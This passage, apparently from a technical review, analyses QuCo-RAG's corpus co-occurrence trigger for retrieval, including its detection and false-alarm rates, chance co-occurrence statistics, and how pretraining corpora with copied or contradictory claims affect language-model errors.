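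The results for common names are the best evidence for the co-occurrence check, because the frequency check doesn't operate there. QuCo-RAG scored about 17 points higher than no retrieval on these questions, though the unexplained 5 points may be part of that gain. It searched 2.81 times per question for names with frequencies of 1,000 to 5,000 and 2.48 times for more common names. The method that searches after every sentence searched about 5.4 times per question, so the co-occurrence check triggered a search for roughly every second sentence. That is a high rate for a check that is supposed to trigger only when 4 trillion tokens contain no evidence. But the model gets three in four of these questions wrong, so many of the searches may be justified.

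### Changing the settings

The system's score hardly depends on its exact settings. EM stayed between 32.2 and 32.7 as the frequency threshold rose from 1,000 to 10 million. With a threshold of 10 million, at most 108 of the 1,000 questions could still skip the first search, so it seems to matter little which questions trigger that search. Using the lowest or highest name frequency in the question instead of the average changed the score by at most 0.5 points.

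Requiring 20 co-occurrences instead of one raised EM to 34.3 and the number of searches from 2.61 to 3.23. Narrowing the window to 50 tokens also led to more searches and a slightly higher score (32.8) than widening it to 2,000 tokens (31.4). These score differences are close to the variation between runs, since two runs with the default settings scored 32.7 and 31.5. On HotpotQA, the two runs had almost the same score, but the first searched 4.47 times per question and the second 2.70 times.

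Between the narrowest and widest windows, the number of searches triggered by the co-occurrence check fell by a fifth, while EM changed by only 1.4 points. Min and colleagues present this stability as robustness, but it also means that the final score is not a sensitive measure of the trigger.

### Long answers and medical questions

The researchers ran two further tests with the 7B model. ASQA consists of ambiguous questions that need an answer of several sentences. The main score there, DR, combines word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L) and a measure of whether the answer contains the right facts (Disambig-F1):

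DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

QuCo-RAG had a higher DR than the single search (28.5 compared with 26.5), but it also had a much higher ROUGE-L (28.9 compared with 22.7). Solving the DR formula for Disambig-F1 gives about 28.1 for QuCo-RAG and 30.9 for the single search. The version of the score in which GPT-4o judges the facts puts them in the same order, at about 18.8 and 20.9. If the researchers computed DR from averages over the whole set, as the formula suggests, QuCo-RAG's answers were closer to the reference in wording but contained fewer of the right facts.

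PubMedQA is a set of questions about findings in medical research. QuCo-RAG answered 66.4% correctly, compared with 63.4% for FLARE and about 55% for DRAGIN, ETC and the model without retrieval. It used about 55 tokens per question, compared with 517 for FLARE. It searched an average of 0.93 times per question, but the comparison doesn't include the baseline that always searches once. That baseline might have done just as well, so the result doesn't show that the corpus counts picked the right moments to search.

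### From better answers to better detection

Better final answers do not by themselves show that a trigger detects more errors. Let b again be the model's error rate, r the trigger's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Let g be the chance that a search corrects a flagged wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a flagged right one. Then

gain in accuracy = b × r × g − (1 − b) × f × h

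The trigger determines r and f, while g and h depend on the query, the search engine and the rewriting step. Without retrieval, the 7B model gets about 80% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions wrong. If a trigger catches half of those errors, accuracy rises by 6 points when the search corrects 15% of the caught errors, and by 12 points when a better query raises that share to 30%.

False alarms barely affect this result. If the trigger also flagged 20% of the right answers and the search made one in five of those wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.8 points. A trigger that flagged answers at random would have a precision of 80%. We therefore can't tell from questions this hard how the check would perform with a model that is usually right, where false alarms matter more.

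The paper's closest thing to a direct detection test is a later analysis of wrong answers, in which the co-occurrence check had flagged about half of the false sentences. The analysis includes no false-alarm rate and no comparable figure for the other triggers. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand but did not score them by token probability, so their sample doesn't show which signal is better either.

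*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) also contradicts the claim in *QuCo-RAG* that internal signals are fundamentally unreliable. In an experiment on HotpotQA and NaturalQA, researchers computed uncertainty from next-token probabilities and kept only the answers whose uncertainty was below a threshold. Accuracy without retrieval fell steadily as they raised the threshold and included less certain answers.

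But repeated errors, which such signals tend to miss, can be common. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) measured how many wrong answers from systems that already use retrieval showed no disagreement across five samples. The share was 42% for a system that searches a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and 59% for one with neural text search. By question set, it ranged from 8% on a set of clinical questions to 55% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Even with twenty samples, 68% of the text-search system's errors on 2WikiMultihopQA showed no disagreement. Outside evidence could therefore help more on 2WikiMultihopQA, the source of most of QuCo-RAG's detailed results, than on questions where the model's errors vary. FLARE and DRAGIN use token-level signals instead of repeated samples, so these figures don't directly measure how many errors they miss.

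### Later work with entity pairs

No independent group seems to have published a replication of QuCo-RAG. The nearest successor is CorVer, the method Fan and colleagues used to train models with pair counts, but it shares two authors and a 0.5-billion-parameter extractor with QuCo-RAG.

CorVer gives some examples of what a pair count adds to a second model's opinion. In one, a model gave the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, as 11777 instead of 11779. GPT-4o-mini accepted the claim, but the pair count for the town and the wrong code was zero.

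Fan and colleagues also tested QuCo-RAG's rule for sentences with several triplets, which is to take the lowest count. A Llama 3.2 3B model trained with this rule reached 61.3% accuracy on TriviaQA, compared with 66.2% when they counted only the first valid triplet. They suspect that the corpus covers secondary claims too thinly, so the rule penalizes true sentences. The same problem would cause unneeded searches in QuCo-RAG, though these probably do less harm than a wrong training signal.

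In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) used infini-gram to count how often the titles of 6,048 academic papers occur near their first authors' names in RedPajama and in the training text of OLMo 2 32B Instruct. Average counts rose with citations, as they expected, and were close to zero for papers with up to four citations. But the counts changed so much with capitalization and punctuation that the researchers used citations instead to measure how widely known a paper is.

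With that measure, three language models got more than 98% of author names wrong for rarely cited papers and less than 37% wrong for highly cited ones. This supports the idea behind the frequency check. It is less encouraging for the co-occurrence check, because a correct author of a rarely cited paper would often have a co-occurrence count of zero.

A zero count can also come from a technical fault. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that an infini-gram index returns nothing when it is down or receives a malformed query, which looks like a zero count. The researchers therefore began every batch of queries with a sentence known to be in the corpus, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", and discarded the batch if the count was zero. CorVer gives a sentence no reward or penalty when its query fails. In a system like QuCo-RAG, a failed query mistaken for a zero would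 trigger retrieval, and the extra passages could raise or lower the final score even though no error had been detected. A fact from pretraining can also have a count of zero when the search works, because the index of the main OLMo 2 pretraining corpus leaves out a final stage of pretraining on a separate mix of text.

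## Which wrong answers does a co-occurrence check miss, and which right ones does it flag?

*QuCo-RAG* tests which false sentences its co-occurrence check misses. The check flags a sentence if two names in it never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the pretraining data. The paper takes 200 wrong answers by the 7B model from each of its two question sets, uses GPT-5.2-Thinking to mark the false sentences, and runs the check on each one.

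| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Flagged by the check | 95 (52%) | 95 (47%) |
| Missed | 88 (48%) | 107 (53%) |
| Misses with a wrong relation | 60 (68% of misses) | 63 (59% of misses) |

The check can miss a wrong relation, or conflation, because the two names do occur together in the corpus even though the answer links them falsely. For example, a model might name Petrak, who wrote the words of the invented opera *The Glass Ferry*, as its composer. Other misses may include names that appear together by chance and sentences where the extractor found no usable pair.

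The detection rate of about 50% is a rough estimate. With samples this small, the true rates could be seven points higher or lower, and a language model produced the labels. If the answers came from the full system, the sample also lacks the errors that the check caught and a search then corrected, so the rate among all errors would be higher. At least 17 of the 200 wrong answers contain no false sentence, since there are only 183 false sentences in total. In those answers, the model may have drawn the wrong conclusion from true facts, or exact-match scoring may have marked a correct answer wrong.

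The sample also can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate, because it includes only the false sentences in wrong answers. A program that flagged half of all sentences at random would have about the same detection rate. The 400 answers probably also contain many true sentences, and running the check on those would have given a false-alarm rate.

### Common names meet by chance

Some wrong answers pass because their names are so common that they turn up near almost anything. Suppose the corpus consists of N windows of 1,000 tokens, and that one name occurs in n₁ of them and another in n₂. If the names were scattered independently, any given window would contain both with probability (n₁/N) × (n₂/N). Over all N windows, the expected number of chance meetings is

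E = n₁ × n₂ / N

A corpus of 4 trillion tokens has N = 4 billion windows. The probability that the names never meet is about e⁻ᴱ.

| Windows with the first name | Windows with the second name | Expected chance meetings | Probability of a zero count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.000025 | over 99.99% |
| 400 | 10 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1,200 | 10 million | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 250 | practically 0 |

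If "Paris" occurs in 10 million windows, a film that occurs in only 1,200 would share a window with it three times on average by chance. A false claim that the film was shot in Paris would therefore pass about 95% of the time. False claims about years also pass easily, since most pages contain several years. The check reliably catches false claims only when the product of the two counts is well below 4 billion, so at least one of the names usually has to be rare.

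A larger corpus makes this worse, because doubling the corpus doubles n₁, n₂ and N, and therefore the number of chance co-occurrences. Narrowing the window reduces them roughly in proportion to its width. When Min and colleagues narrowed it from 1,000 tokens to 50 on 2WikiMultihopQA, the searches triggered by the co-occurrence check rose only from 1.68 to 2.03 per question. Either most of the pairs that passed were related, or the names were so common that they still appeared within 50 tokens of each other by chance.

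Independence is a crude assumption, because names from the same subject tend to appear on the same pages. A model asked about an Italian film tends to name an Italian director, and the two may appear together in lists of films or festival programmes. The formula therefore probably underestimates how often a plausible wrong answer appears alongside the name in the question. Names from unrelated subjects or different languages appear together less often than it predicts.

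One remedy is to compare the actual count c with the count expected by chance, using the ratio cN/(n₁n₂). The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. If the film and "Paris" share four windows, the ratio is 1.3, barely above chance, so a check based on the ratio would flag the claim. But if the film's screenwriter occurs in 100 windows and shares five of them with the film, the ratio is about 170,000, so the check would pass an answer that wrongly names the screenwriter as the director.

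The ratio can also be high by chance when names are rare. If one name appears in 100 windows and another in 1,000, a single accidental co-occurrence gives them a ratio of 40,000. If the film really was shot in Paris but only one page says so, the check can't distinguish that page from a chance co-occurrence, so it flags a true claim.

### Strong associations produce confident errors

Normalising doesn't help with conflations because the names in them really are associated, and that association often leads the model to the error. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, asked four open models trained on the Pile to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". They counted how many Pile documents contained both the subject and each possible answer. These are some of the errors of GPT-J, the largest of the four at 6 billion parameters,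 with these counts for each answer.

| Fact asked for | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of Bell Labs | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Tim Mitchell's birthplace | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Country of origin of *La Promesse* | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Yutaka Abe's place of death | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |

All four wrong answers share many documents with the subject, so a check for a zero count would very probably pass them. In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer shared more documents with the subject than the right one did. This happened most often when the right answer rarely appeared with the subject. The figure was 95% of failures when the right answer appeared in about 1% of the subject's documents, and 42% when it appeared in about 37%.

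The study used only facts whose answer is a single item in the models' vocabulary, which favours common words such as the names of large cities. Answers to open questions include rarer names, so a lookup would probably catch more errors in them.

Following associations usually works, which helps explain why models learn them. When Kang and Choi limited the candidates to plausible answers for each type of question, always picking the one that shared the most documents with the subject gave the right answer about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J did. Any corpus check that favours the best-supported candidate would make the same errors. Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models struggle to learn new facts from a few texts because they tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact itself.

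A related effect appears when a question has more than one condition. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, when asked for outstanding female AI scientists, included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of the more common combination in the model's training corpus and none of the requested one. They call this knowledge overshadowing, because the model answers as if the rarer condition were absent. A co-occurrence check would pass Bengio as an AI scientist, since that part of the answer is right.

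To test whether imbalance causes such errors, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one kind of example was 10 to 100 times as frequent as another. They divided the rate at which a model gave the common answer to the rare question by the rate at which it answered the common question correctly. For Llama 2 7B and questions about when an event happened, this ratio rose from 46% to 71% as the imbalance grew from 10:1 to 100:1. The fine-tuning data included the right answer to the rare question, so a gap in the data can't explain the errors.

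In later experiments, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models on sequences of random tokens to control the imbalance exactly. They found that the rate R follows

R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P₀ are constants. Each tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. The rate also rose with the logarithm of model size. That sits awkwardly with the general finding that larger models know more facts, but Kang and Choi's results suggest how both can hold. Their larger models answered more questions correctly, yet accuracy still depended on how often the subject and the answer occurred together.

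### What the model's own scores show on these errors

For conflations, model-internal scores tend to fail in the same cases as the lookup. Wang and colleagues' detectors were barely better than guessing when the question and answer had the strongest links. One of their examples, from SimpleQA, asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

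The paper's measure of shared Wikipedia articles corrects for how common the names are. "Computer scientist" scored 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy, and Adve's name scored 0.0006 with the ACM and 0.0002 with the Academy. A lookup would therefore find articles that mention both Adve and the ACM, which is the wrong answer, and the ACM would score higher than the Academy, which is the right one.

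Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why confidence fails here. They consider a regression model that predicts a label of +1 or −1 for each input. In one region of inputs, the label is the same 99% of the time, so its average is ±0.98. In another, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its average is 0. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a model that generalises well gives outputs close to ±0.98 throughout the first region, even for inputs it never saw in training. A rule that treats an input as known when the absolute value of the output exceeds a fixed threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept these unseen inputs. Unseen inputs would be easy to spot if the model only memorised its training examples, but such a model could not answer anything new.

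The theorem covers kernel regression and very wide neural networks, which are much simpler than a language model in use. It also counts a confident answer about an unseen input as a detection failure even if the answer is right, as 99% of such answers would be in the first region. So the theorem shows that confidence can't separate memory from inference, which is weaker than showing that it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

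Training models to admit ignorance did not solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to reply "I don't know" to questions about invented people who were absent from the training data. As surnames became better predictors of facts such as birthplace, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about the people who were in the data. Larger models did no better. The wording of a question can also mislead a detector. When the researchers tied particular question templates to one attribute, the AUROC of a detector based on token probability fell from nearly perfect to much lower.

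One kind of internal test does target these errors, by hiding part of the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If hiding "female" hardly changes the list of AI scientists, the model was probably ignoring that word. The 2024 overshadowing paper reports an F1 score of up to 82% for predicting errors this way, before the model writes its answer. The 2025 version of the method uses the same comparison to strengthen the neglected part of the prompt, which improved accuracy by 13% to 28% on three question sets built around misleading associations. Neither figure shows how well the method would work on ordinary questions, where the neglected condition may not matter.

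### Searching for the relation as well

Most of the missed errors were wrong relations, so Min and colleagues tried adding the relation to the search. If two names occur together, the extended check looks up the head, relation and tail as one continuous phrase, such as "Beowulf & Grendel directed by Sturla Gunnarsson". If the phrase never occurs in the corpus, the system searches for sources.

This raised the detection rate on the same false sentences from 52% to 81% on HotpotQA and from 47% to 77% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Final answers improved by 2.4 and 2.1 points, respectively. Searches per question rose by 39% on HotpotQA (from 2.70 to 3.74) and by 51% on 2WikiMultihopQA (from 2.43 to 3.68), so the developers left the extension off by default.

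The check's main weakness is that many true claims would also fail it. In one of the extractor's training examples, "Beowulf & Grendel was directed by Sturla Gunnarsson" loses its "was", so a page with that exact sentence would not match. Another example becomes "Coulson Wallop father Nigel Wallop", which hardly anyone would write. Pages may also put the director first, add the year after the title or use "a film by". A quarter to nearly a half of ordinary five-token phrases were missing from the corpus that Zhang, Gotti and colleagues searched, and most of the extractor's phrases are longer than that.

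The table applies the precision formula to a model that gets 20% of its sentences wrong and to one that gets 80% wrong. It assumes that the co-occurrence check alone catches 50% of false sentences and flags 5% of true ones. It also assumes that adding the relation check raises detection to 80%, but flags some share of the true sentences that passed the first check. The detection rates are close to the measured ones, but all the other figures are assumptions.

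| Check | True sentences flagged | Precision, 20% wrong | Precision, 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence only | 5% | 71% | 98% |
| With relation, 10% of true phrases missing | 14.5% | 58% | 96% |
| With relation, 30% missing | 33.5% | 37% | 91% |
| With relation, 60% missing | 62% | 24% | 84% |

For the more accurate model, precision stays at 71% only if no more than about 3% of the true phrases are missing. For the weaker model, most flags mark real errors even when the relation check is very crude. The 7B model gets most 2WikiMultihopQA questions wrong without retrieval, so its final answers there could improve even if the phrase search rejected most true claims.

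A looser search would reject fewer true claims, but it would also miss more errors. Infini-gram could look for the two names and any of several relation words within the same window, for example "Petrak", "The Glass Ferry" and "composer" or "composed". But a page that credits Marrant with the music and Petrak with the words contains all of these, so the false claim passes again. Telling the false claim from a true one requires reading the page. *QuCo-RAG* lists as future work a model that judges whether a retrieved text entails the claim.

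### Right answers that the check flags

QuCo-RAG's false-alarm rate is unknown, but the sentences Fan and colleagues checked by hand allow a rough estimate. If 10% of all sentences had a zero count and 30% were wrong, as assumed earlier, their figures imply that the check would flag about 3.4% of the correct sentences. Their counts come from Wikipedia alone, which will be missing more true pairs than a full pretraining corpus.

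The check can flag a right answer when the corpus uses a different name for the same thing. A person may appear under a maiden name, a stage name or initials, and a film under its original title. Min and colleagues give the example of "NYC" and "New York City". They argue that related names usually occur together in some form in so large a corpus, but the check searches only for the form that the model used.

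Foreign names appear in more forms. In the developers' own example, a model invented "Anna Żuławski" as the mother of the Polish director Xawery Żuławski. A Polish page would call her Żuławska, and an English page might drop the accents and call her "Zulawska". If she had existed, a search for the model's spelling could easily have found nothing. Names transliterated from Russian, Arabic or Chinese vary even more, because several spelling systems are in use.

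The check can flag correct dates and miss wrong ones. One example answer in the prompt gives a director's date of death as "19 June 2013". A page that has "June 19, 2013" doesn't match, so the check could flag a correct date. If the model gives only the year, the search will probably find "2013" near the director's name whether or not he died then.

The extractor also makes errors. In a test on sentences containing facts, 6.7% of the names it produced were not in the reference list, and a garbled name will usually have a count of zero. A single zero is enough to flag a sentence, so small error rates add up. If each true pair had an independent 5% chance of a false zero, the check would flag 14% of true sentences with three pairs. An answer made of five such sentences would get at least one false flag more than half the time.

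Better matching and extraction could remove many of these false alarms, but would not help with facts that a model correctly infers. In the film example, pages about *Polish-Russian War* name its director, and pages about the director name his mother, Małgorzata Braunek. A model can combine the two and correctly state that Braunek is the mother of the film's director, though the film and Braunek may never share a window. QuCo-RAG mostly avoids this by telling the model to state one fact per sentence, so that each step can be checked separately, but ordinary answers often leave out the intermediate steps.

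Models may also learn simple facts from text that never mentions the subject and the answer together. *Rewriting History* (2025) replaced documents in a batch of training data and retrained a model from a saved checkpoint. Adding documents that mention both the subject and the answer improved accuracy on the chosen facts in all cases. The results also suggested that documents that don't mention both help the model learn a fact. The experiment doesn't prove that a model can learn a fact with a co-occurrence count of zero, because an earlier batch may have contained the pair.

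The check can also flag correct answers about events after the corpus ends. A model without retrieval rarely gives such answers, but a system that searches can. If the corpus ends in 2024 and the model correctly names the winner of a 2025 match from a retrieved report, the check will not find the match and the winner together in the corpus, so it will trigger another search.

Min and colleagues consider false alarms acceptable because an unnecessary search does little harm compared with an undetected error. That is reasonable for a system that only decides when to search, though irrelevant passages can sometimes lead the model away from a right answer. Min and colleagues also suggest using corpus counts to let a model decline to answer. Each false alarm would then withhold a correct answer, most often about obscure people, foreign names and facts that few pages state, where users are least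 able to find the answer elsewhere.

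## What if the training data state the error or contradict themselves?

A corpus lookup passes a wrong answer if some page in the corpus states it. Better name matching can't prevent this, and neither can reading the page, because the page does make the claim.

### Tracing errors back to the corpus

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched pretraining corpora for false claims that language models had made. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts from nine tasks, such as writing Python programs, summarising news articles and describing historical events, and used automatic checkers to look for false claims in the roughly 150,000 responses. They traced some of these claims and sorted them into three types.

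- Type A: the corpus contains the correct fact, but the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the corpus contains the false claim, or a passage that becomes false out of context.
- Type C: the corpus contains neither the correct fact nor the false claim.

An error can be both type A and type B. The paper's example is a corpus with news articles that place Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that place it in Kenya.

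The researchers searched with WIMBD, a tool that looks up text in open corpora. OLMo was the only traced model with published training data, so they searched that data, Dolma, for its errors. They searched C4 for the Llama models' errors and OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, for those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test differed by task.

| False claim | What the researchers looked for | Result |
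|---|---|---|
| A Python package that the package index lacks | The package's name | Found for 38% of OLMo's packages and up to 72% for other models |
| A meeting between historical figures whose lives did not overlap | Both names in one document | Rarely found |
| A senator's university | The right university in a Wikipedia article, and the wrong one in ten sampled documents | The right one was commonly there for the Llama models |
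| A term wrongly added to a simplified text | The term | Found for 65% of 49 samples |
| A fact that OLMo added to a summary | Evidence in ten relevant documents | None found |

The paper gives the counts for the meetings and the senators only in charts. The shares are also hard to compare, because finding a package's name anywhere is much easier than finding a document that states a particular falsehood. A corpus search can't find the source of most errors in summaries. In summaries by the most accurate models, 83% of the errors were misreadings of the article in the prompt.

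Ravichander and colleagues read matching documents for five packages per model. Some names belonged to a module inside somebody's own project, and others to a discontinued package, a function within another package, or a program in another language. The model had taken these names out of context from pages that were not wrong, so the package figures are not evidence of widespread misinformation.

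The index lists some packages under a different name from the one the model gave, so the model may not have been wrong about them. One of the listed "hallucinations" is `rest_framework`, the name programmers use to import a real package that the index calls `djangorestframework`.

### Which types a lookup can flag

The three types depend partly on whether the corpus contains the right fact, but a lookup searches only for the model's answer. When that answer is wrong, the result depends on whether the corpus contains it.

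| | Some text states the wrong answer | No text states the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Some text states the right answer** | Types A and B: passes | Type A: flagged |
| **No text states the right answer** | Type B: passes | Type C: flagged |

This table assumes that the lookup detects whether a document states a claim. A check that only tested whether the claim's terms appear in the same document would also pass the conflations in the right-hand column. The senators are probably an example, since a senator and a famous university are likely to appear together in many documents. The check might therefore miss the wrong university even though Wikipedia gives the right one.

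A lookup works best on the invented meetings. One prompt was about a supposedly famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. The names in such pairs rarely appear in the same document, so a co-occurrence check would flag most of the invented meetings. It could do so before the model answers, because both names are in the question.

A search for the package name would flag 45 of the 73 packages OLMo invented (62%) and 8 of the 29 that Llama 3 70B invented (28%). A search of the package index would catch all of them with almost no effort.

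### Misconceptions in real corpora

*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) covers a more worrying kind of type B error. It estimates how many documents in three open corpora support disputed medical claims. The table gives the share of documents that support each claim, with the estimated number in brackets.

| Claimed link | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and autism | 31% (46,000) | 44% (700) | 25% (19,000) |
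| Ivermectin and COVID | 30% (27,000) | no figure | 35% (7,700) |
| Fluoride and cancer | 61% (5,000) | 75% (130) | 56% (3,300) |
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 66% (330) | 95% (45) | 54% (83) |

A search of Dolma for "vaccines" and "autism" returns the same large count whether a model repeats the myth or denies it. If the 46,000 documents that support the link are 31% of those discussing it, then roughly 100,000 others discuss it without supporting it. A rule that accepts a claim when most documents discussing it support it would reject the vaccine claim but accept the claims about fluoride and magnets in all three corpora.

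Models repeat popular errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a test of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were less truthful, perhaps because they imitate the corpus better, including its errors. These models are old, but whichever model repeats an error from its training data, a lookup can find text that supports it.

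### Why copies inflate the count

Websites copy each other, so the number of documents that make a claim can be far larger than the number of people who checked it. Suppose one fan site wrongly dates the first night of the invented opera *The Glass Ferry* to 1931 and 40 other sites copy the page. A search would find 41 documents with the wrong date, so requiring at least 20 matches instead of one, as Min and colleagues tried for name pairs, would not catch the error.

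A program could fetch the matching documents and count two as one if they share a run of, say, 30 words around the claim. This would merge verbatim copies, but paraphrases of the same encyclopedia entry by different writers would still count separately.

A copied page adds no new evidence that a claim is true, so a count meant to judge the claim's truth should include the page only once. But each copy gives the model another chance to learn the claim, even if it learns better from varied wording. A count meant to predict the model's answer should therefore give copies some weight.

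### Measuring disagreement in the corpus

When the corpus contains both the right answer and the wrong one, searching only for the model's answer won't reveal the disagreement. A program could measure that disagreement in five steps.

1. List the candidate answers. Sampling the model won't reveal the alternatives to a confident error, so the program also has to collect the answers that appear in passages about the subject.
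2. Find the passages that mention the subject with each candidate.
3. Read each passage and keep it only if it asserts the answer.
4. Merge the copies and count the remaining passages for each candidate.
5. Turn the counts into shares pᵢ and compute their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, as semantic entropy does for a model's own answers.

Suppose 900 documents date the opera's first night to 1934, the right year, and 300 date it to 1931. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits. With two candidate years, the entropy is 0 if all the documents agree and 1 bit if they split evenly.

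| Documents for 1934 (right) | Documents for 1931 (wrong) | Entropy | Share for 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 900 | 300 | 0.81 bits | 25% |
| 300 | 900 | 0.81 bits | 75% |
| 20 | 1,180 | 0.12 bits | 98% |
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 100% |

Entropy is the same whichever year the model gave, so it can help identify doubtful questions but can't by itself show that a particular answer is wrong. The share of the model's own answer is more useful for judging that answer. If the model wrongly says 1931, a share of 25% is a reason to doubt it, but a share of 98% is not.

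Entropy also doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. Nine documents that disagree with three others give 0.81 bits as well, and a single document gives 0 bits, the same as 1,200 documents that agree.

Duplicates can change which answer has the majority. If the 900 documents that give 1934 are copies of 20 original pages and the 300 that give 1931 are copies of 60, counting each original once gives 1931 the majority, while the entropy stays at 0.81 bits.

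Training documents can also disagree without any of them being wrong. DynamicQA, a question set from 2024, sorts facts into those that stay the same, those that change over time and those that people dispute. A corpus collected over many years will name several prime ministers of the same country, each correct when the document was written. A person can also have two occupations. A conflict check would flag questions about such facts unless it accounted for dates and allowed more than one right answer.

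### Reading what each passage claims

Co-occurrence counts can't supply the numbers for this calculation. A page with the sentence "The first night, often wrongly given as 1931, was in 1934" would count for both years. Some phrases are also common even though hardly anyone means them. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example "pigs fly".

A language model could read the passages, but its mistakes would look like disagreement among them. When Ravichander and colleagues checked their automatic verifiers by hand, those that compared claims with a text matched human judgments in 91% to 92% of cases. Suppose the model misjudges 9% of passages and always records the other year. A corpus in which every passage says 1934 would then appear to have an entropy of 0.44 bits, more than half the value for the real 900–300 split.

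Reading every passage would take a lot of computation, so the program would have to sample them. Ten documents, the number that Ravichander and colleagues read for each senator, is too few to measure how the documents split. If 10% of the documents state the false claim, a random sample of ten will contain none of them about 35% of the time. A random sample of 100 will almost always contain at least one, and if the true share is 25%, the sample's estimate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

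### What models learn from contradictory text

The corpus count is more useful for detecting errors if it also predicts which of two conflicting answers the model gives. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each came with one right and one wrong solution. The wrong solutions contained random mistakes in one corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

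The main measure was the share of probability that the model gave to the right solution:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + Σ P(wrongᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error program could produce. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. The usual test, which compares the right solution with one wrong solution, is misleading here. If a model spreads half of its probability over twelve wrong solutions, each gets about 4%, so the right solution is more probable in every comparison even though the wrong solutions together are just as probable.

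With random mistakes, the largest of the main models (86 million parameters) gave the right solution a share of 59.0% and scored 87.4% on the usual test. With the consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, so the model had no preference for the truth. The difference between the two kinds of error remained in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

When Krestnikov consistently swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as Japan for France, models trained on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

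When consistent falsehoods outnumbered truths in the training data, the models usually preferred the falsehoods. They did so in 72% of cases when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. A popular misconception is also a consistent falsehood, so if the result carries over, a model will tend to learn it because it is common in the training data, which is also why a lookup would pass it. Whether the result carries over is far from certain, because the models were small and most of the tests used maths, where a model can learn a method instead of memorising each answer.

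The maths experiment also shows that entropy, when scored separately for each question, doesn't detect a pattern of error that runs through many questions. Each problem had one right and one wrong solution in both corpora, so its entropy was 1 bit in both. But on 500 test problems, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% when the mistakes in its training data were random and 35.5% when they followed a consistent rule.

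Larger pretrained models also change their answers after further training on contradictory text. *ConflictBank* (2024) reports continued pretraining on 1.06 billion tokens of mixed original and conflicting data. With one part conflicting data to two parts original, the rate at which two models gave the original answer fell by 41.5% and 37.6%. The rate recovered when the researchers put the original evidence in the prompt, which supports using retrieval when a corpus contains contradictions.

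In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on false versions of individual facts and tested each type of fact with ten prompts. The table shows what happened to the facts that the model got right before this training.

| Answers after training on the false version | Share of known facts |
|---|---|
| Both the right and the false answer, depending on the prompt | 37.2% |
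| Only the false answer | 29.1% |
| Only the right answer | 12.2% |
| Neither | 21.4% |

Varying the prompt would reveal the conflict for the first group of facts but not for the second, where the model had once answered correctly but later gave only the false answer. Its original pretraining data presumably still state the right answer, so searching them for competing answers might expose these errors.

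### Style and source

Frequency is not the only factor in which version a model learns. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, and each set appeared in five biographies written in its own style. The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the facts from one style than to those from the other.

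The model preferred newspaper style to novel style in 63.9% of cases and to social media style in 60.7%, and it preferred correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5%. Both sides of each comparison had equal counts, so a corpus search would have found an even split. In tests on Pythia models of different sizes, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

Li and colleagues think that models learn to favor the kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they added invented newspaper names to the biographies and varied how often each group of newspapers agreed with other documents. When both groups agreed equally often, the model favored neither. As one group agreed more often, the model increasingly favored its claims, even about people for whom there was no other evidence. The model had also favored newspaper style over novels,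 and the researchers could reverse this by making the novels agree with the majority.

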